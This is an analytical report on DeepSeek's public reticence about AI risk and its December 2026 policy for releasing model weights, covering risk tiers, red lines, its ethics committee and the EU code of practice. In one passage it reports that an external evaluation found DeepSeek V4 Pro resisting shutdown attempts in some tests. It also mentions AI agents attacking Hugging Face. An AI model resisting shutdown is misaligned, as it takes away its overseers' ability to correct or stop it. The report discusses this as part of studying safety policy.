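Some people at DeepSeek may have stayed out of the debate because they thought it focused on the wrong danger. To someone who believes the worst outcome is a single company controlling AGI, warnings about misuse can look like excuses for keeping models closed. A developer who believed this would respond by releasing better models for free.

The engineer Liu Shengyu stated the belief in its most extreme form in his September 2026 post against an Anthropic monopoly. Suspicion of American warnings was common in the Chinese industry at the time. Dagens PS's *Kina tiger om AI-riskerna trots oron från USA:s techbjässar*, a Swedish summary of reporting by the US broadcaster CNBC, quotes the founder Renjie Guo, who did not think it was a coincidence that American companies began issuing warnings once Chinese companies had built superior AI. Ray Von, who runs the software company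 OpenPie, thought the publicity around American fears was a little exaggerated and said this was why China gave them less weight.

At Wuzhen, Feng Ji, head of the video game studio Game Science, called the concentration of AI in fewer companies a huge risk and praised DeepSeek as a "Chinese answer" to it. The Geopolitechs transcript then credits DeepSeek's Chen with saying that the technology should empower ordinary people and not end up with a few companies. But the passage continues straight into Feng's second point, so the attribution is probably a mistake, and the remark is weak evidence of what anyone at DeepSeek thought.

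Liang's remarks don't support this explanation well either. In Wu's account, Liang told investors that he was willing to help even competitors such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, and that "those who take more will be defeated by those who take less". He was predicting that monopolists would fail, so he had little reason to regard monopoly as the great danger of the age.

The belief also gives a company no reason to keep quiet. In September 2026, Chinese officials and newspapers were accusing American developers of wanting to dominate the market. DeepSeek could have joined in at no political risk and advertised its free models, but it took no public position. Although fear of monopoly is a plausible reason for some of its staff to value open weights, it does not explain the company's silence well.

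### Few people, few chips and other priorities

DeepSeek was small and short of computing power. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* put it at about 150 engineers, as many people as OpenAI had in 2020, and Liang told investors that the company had achieved its results with a twentieth of the computing power America had. Half of its core researchers were labelling data, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, a translation compiled by Momentum Works. A company in that position might postpone expensive safety tests and never hire anyone to write about them.

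A shortage of resources alone does not explain much, because a public warning requires no chips. Liang said that exploratory research needs very few chips and does not tie up staff, because it depends on ideas. OpenAI was no bigger than DeepSeek when it delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. DeepSeek had more than 50 billion yuan from investors after June 2026, but still took almost six more months to publish a policy.

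DeepSeek's priorities better explain why it said so little. ChinaTalk took Liang's omission of the dangers of AGI as a possible sign that he was less worried about the race than others are. He treated the pursuit of AGI as worthwhile in itself and rejected whatever did not serve that goal, so DeepSeek deliberately left many of its products unimproved and considered closing its consumer services. If hallucination, which every user notices, was not a priority, catastrophic risk would have ranked lower still.

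His dislike of formal rules may have mattered too. He told the investors that DeepSeek had no performance targets and that nobody had written down the vision that held it together. A few dozen colleagues can work that way, but it leaves no document on risk to publish. Wu wrote in his July 2026 commentary on the remarks that published rules on evaluation and incidents would be a sign that DeepSeek was turning a small team's tacit understanding into an institution. The release policy came five months later and included such rules on evaluation.

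Much of this depends on a transcript that Liang has not confirmed, and on one meeting with an audience that wanted to hear about profits. The evidence is consistent with safety being a low priority for DeepSeek, but the company's tests in *Nature* and its reported frontier-risk evaluation show that it had some interest in the subject.

### Which explanations hold up best

No insider has said why DeepSeek kept quiet, so any ranking depends on which explanation accounts for the most facts with the fewest exceptions:

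1. Liang's reserve and the company's small need for publicity best explain the lack of interviews and speeches. The evidence is fairly firm, because several sources described the habit before anyone had a political reason to invent it.
2. Low priority best explains why Liang left out catastrophic risk even when he was talking freely. Confidence here is moderate and would rise if he confirmed the transcript.
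3. Political exposure probably reinforced the silence from early 2025. This is also a moderate judgement, since the reported media instruction has a single unnamed source.
4. Confidentiality is the best explanation for the unpublished evaluation, but it explains little else. The evidence is thin.
5. Concern about foreign bans and open weights is plausible as a secondary motive, with no direct evidence and the *Nature* paper against it.
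6. Fear of monopoly is the weakest explanation, as it gave DeepSeek a reason to speak.

The order of the top three explanations is the least certain part. From February 2025 onwards, a shy founder, a founder with other priorities and a founder under instructions would all have acted much the same in public. The private meeting helps slightly to distinguish them, because Liang was willing to tell investors about noncompliant chips, a far more delicate subject for a Chinese company than the general dangers of AI. Since he was willing to discuss that, fear probably wasn't why he left out catastrophic risk.

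If DeepSeek said little mainly because it was reserved and gave the subject low priority, the symposium could not have changed much there. More latitude helps an executive who wants to speak but is afraid to, and little in the record suggests that Liang was waiting for permission.

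## What does DeepSeek's December 2026 release policy change?

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted on its website a 12-page summary of its policy for managing "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that very capable models might cause. The term is close in meaning to catastrophic risk. The summary was the company's first public statement of when it would withhold a model's weights.

A year earlier, DeepSeek had not mentioned safety tests when it released its V3.2 model, as Shakeel Hashim complained in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private. Under the new policy, DeepSeek must publish a model card (a description of the model and its limits) with every general-purpose model. In the card, DeepSeek must confirm that it has evaluated the model, summarise the results and explain its decision to release the model.

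### The procedure

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, goes through the document section by section. DeepSeek's staff assess a model for risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area they ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 explained that the second question matters because a model that can deceive people is less dangerous if it doesn't tend to.

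They then place the model in one of three tiers, separately for each area:

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | It passes the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages |
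| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier reference models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

A red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The analysis compares it with the risk that remains after all safeguards, and the difference is the safety margin. DeepSeek's staff must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is and record how uncertain their estimates are. They must also record how much the release would add to existing dangers, by itself and combined with other models.

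The policy treats downloadable weights separately from DeepSeek's online services. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company must test every open-weight candidate without the online service's safeguards, which downloaded copies lack. DeepSeek had already reported that R1 was much less safe without its external filter, but only months after publishing R1's weights.

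If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. According to Phoenix Tech, it can then pause, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities. The L3 rule restricts only the weights, so DeepSeek could still offer an L3 model through its website if it judged the risk there acceptable.

### An invented model

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model, M. The scores in this example are made up, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability. Real evaluations would give many uncertain results in each area.

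| Risk area | Strongest open model | Frontier models | M | M's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 58 | L2 |
| Loss of human control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

M's average score is about 56, below the frontier average of 70. A developer that looked only at averages would put M in the middle tier and miss that it is as good at hacking as the best models. DeepSeek classifies each area separately, so M's L3 result in hacking is enough to block publication of its weights.

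DeepSeek could now try to show that M stays well below the red line for cyberattacks. It could also keep the weights private and offer M only online, or train a version without the hacking skills. If that version scored 55 on cyberattacks, its cyberattack level would fall to L1, and manipulation would become the area with the strictest conditions. The company would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval before publishing the weights.

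### How often would the top tier apply?

If DeepSeek stays behind its American competitors, the policy probably won't often change what it releases. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI as a whole is six to seven months behind. A company that far behind can publish most of its models without reaching L3.

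But a model can trail overall and still lead in one area. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in July 2026, within a day of its release, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a ranking for one kind of programming. A similar result in hacking would trigger the L3 rule.

Judging by an outside evaluation, DeepSeek's recent V4 Pro model would probably have passed at L1, the lowest tier, in every area. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, which published its results in the last week of November. Concordia found the model's dangerous abilities to be below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas it tested, as Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026) reported. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek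 V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and did not let DeepSeek review or veto the findings.

The same evaluation found behaviour that the tiers may not capture. In some tests V4 Pro resisted attempts to shut it down, although it had little ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. DeepSeek's staff are supposed to test for such tendencies as well as for ability, and they can refuse to release a model in any tier. It is unclear how much a bad tendency would count against releasing a model of modest ability.

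Concordia assessed a model that DeepSeek had released in August, so the findings came too late to affect the decision to release it. The new policy requires evaluation before release.

### Who judges the margin?

DeepSeek's own ethics committee approves risky releases. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts, but according to 刘 it does so only when it sees a need, and the reported rules don't give them a vote. The people who make the decision therefore work for the company that wants the release. 刘 doubted that companies would keep such promises when safety conflicted with commercial interests.

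It is also unclear how to measure the margin. A red line for biological risk might be the point where a model gives a novice serious help in making a pathogen, but there is no accepted unit for a model's distance from that point. Zhidongxi listed this among the problems the whole industry still had to solve.

For each release, DeepSeek must publish a summary of results on the model card, including any external evaluations, but the record of the safety margin is internal. An outsider might learn that DeepSeek considered a model safe enough but be unable to check the calculation. If DeepSeek withholds a model, it may never publish a card for it, so the public could remain unaware of the most worrying results.

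The comparison with other models creates a different problem, because the standard changes as new models are released. If a competitor publishes an open model that scores 90 on cyberattacks, M, at 82, falls below the strongest open model, and its tier drops from L3 to L1 although it is as dangerous as before. If several developers used such rules, each could treat the most reckless release so far as the baseline.

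The argument for this approach is reasonable, but it assumes that all models are dangerous in the same way. Criminals who can already download a stronger model gain little from a weaker one, so withholding M would deprive honest users of it and protect few people. However, a weaker model that runs on cheap hardware may reach more attackers, and each additional model gives them another set of weaknesses to exploit. The committee could catch such cases if it takes the requirement to estimate combined effects seriously.

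Many other developers have avoided a standard that shifts when a competitor releases something worse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, describes policies based instead on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. DeepSeek's red lines may work similarly, but its tier rules don't require a red-line analysis for an L1 model.

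Finally, testing the model with its online filters switched off is less severe than testing it against a determined attacker, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Concordia warned that people with enough skill could get around these protections in V4 Pro. Under the policy, DeepSeek should prefer safeguards that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, though an attacker may be able to put it back. Licence terms that forbid misuse will not stop a criminal.

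DeepSeek promises to follow public reports about its models after release and to accept complaints. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told Global Times that safety also requires monitoring and protection while a model is running, which DeepSeek cannot provide for downloaded copies.

### The resemblance to the EU's code

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows developers how to comply. No Chinese company was among the original signatories.

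DeepSeek's document has a lot in common with the code:

| | EU code of practice | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four, without radiological and nuclear threats |
| Sources of risk | A model's capabilities, its tendencies and what it has access to | Capabilities, tendencies, available resources and the setting in which it runs |
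| Tiers | Set by what the model can do | Set by comparison with other models |
| Oversight | The developer reports to the EU's AI Office | An internal committee |

Both documents also define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", and IT Home reports that the company attributes this risk to "high-impact" capabilities, another expression from the Act. The drafters had very likely read the code or something based on it.

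The main differences from the code all give DeepSeek more freedom. Like DeepSeek's policy, the code lets developers do less work if their model resembles an earlier one, but only if they have good grounds to consider the earlier model safe. DeepSeek's tiers don't require developers to check that the reference models are safe, so a company that followed only DeepSeek's policy would not meet the code.

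DeepSeek probably drew on more than the European code. An AI-generated article on Sina Finance claims that it also used a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. This is unconfirmed but plausible, since Concordia has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek and the laboratory's researchers use red lines in their own evaluations.

### Why December 2026?

DeepSeek gave only a general reason for the policy. According to National Business Daily, it wrote that more and more research suggested the most advanced models might already have the potential for systemic consequences. That was also true months earlier, so it doesn't explain the timing, and any explanation of the timing is a hypothesis.

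European law explains the policy's content better than its date. The code had been public for almost 17 months, and the Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine developers of such models. DeepSeek may have been late, and it may be unsure whether the extra duties apply to it. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do because, as Tech Jack Solutions noted, the company has not disclosed how much computation it used to train V4. The drafters could also have borrowed the four risk areas from other developers, who already used them, without considering European regulators.

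**Signals from Beijing** fit the date better. In a July speech, Xi endorsed both open source and human control, leaving companies to reconcile the two. *Will China crack down on open weight models* (Webster, 2026) noted that observers had predicted forced closure since R1 came out, yet Chinese companies kept publishing weights. Then in October the government proposed export controls that could cover AI models. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke, The Straits Times, 2026) argued that Beijing was letting open models keep flowing while making clear that it could stop them.

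A developer in that position has a motive to show that it can tell safe releases from dangerous ones itself, before officials do it more crudely. DeepSeek's long defense of open weights as good for research, transparency and the economy fits this motive. But no official is known to have asked for the policy, and a company worried about European or American regulators would have defended open weights too.

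**The year's incidents** gave every developer a reason to act. AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and in October CrowdStrike reported that hackers were using DeepSeek's model. Fangcun's shutdown tests followed later that month. These events would explain why DeepSeek took cyberattacks and loss of control seriously, though they had little to do with harmful manipulation or chemical weapons.

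American companies also announced new precautions shortly before DeepSeek published its policy. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused some internal training, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. DeepSeek is unlikely to have written 12 pages of rules and set up a committee in the next three days, so Amodei's proposal could at most have affected the publication date.

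**Other Chinese developers** had already moved:

- Zhipu worked with Concordia in September on a risk-management framework for open-weight models.
- Moonshot limited the hacking abilities of its newest model about a month later.
- Tencent, besides filtering hacking material out of Hy4's training data, had the model assessed by Fangcun and by Alice, a safety company with Israeli and American roots, before publishing the weights in November, according to Báo Mới.
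- Alibaba kept the weights of its latest main Qwen model to itself, which may have been a commercial decision. It still publishes others, and TechNode listed a new open Qwen4 model on 4 December.

DeepSeek went further than Moonshot and Tencent in one respect, by adopting rules for all its future releases rather than making decisions about particular models. But its policy came after their decisions and after Zhipu's framework. By December, a leading open-weight developer without any stated precautions would have stood out, and Concordia, which worked with several of these companies, could easily have carried ideas between them.

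The example of other developers probably best explains the policy's date, and the incidents probably explain why they all acted at once. The European code best explains the wording. Official pressure may have contributed, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Confidence in this ranking should be low because most of these events fell within the same five months and no one at DeepSeek has explained how the company decided.

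### A company policy without a founder's speech

Liang is not known to have commented on the policy. DeepSeek calls it an internal framework, and a committee that includes legal and policy staff oversees it, so it reveals little about what Liang believes or would risk saying in public. It names loss of human control as a danger, but Xi and China's own safety framework had already done so.

The policy is still a firmer commitment than a speech would have been. If DeepSeek publishes a very capable model without the promised evaluation summary, anyone can see that it has broken its own rules. A spoken warning about AI, like the one DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli gave at Wuzhen, gives outsiders nothing similar to check.

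The policy also puts conditions on publishing DeepSeek's models, which Liang had presented as settled. In 2024 he said DeepSeek would not close its models, and in the leaked transcript from May 2026 he expected to publish even the strongest ones. He can still do so as long as they stay below the frontier in all four areas or his committee finds a sufficient margin. The policy could prevent a release if DeepSeek achieved its ambition of catching up with the best models in the world.
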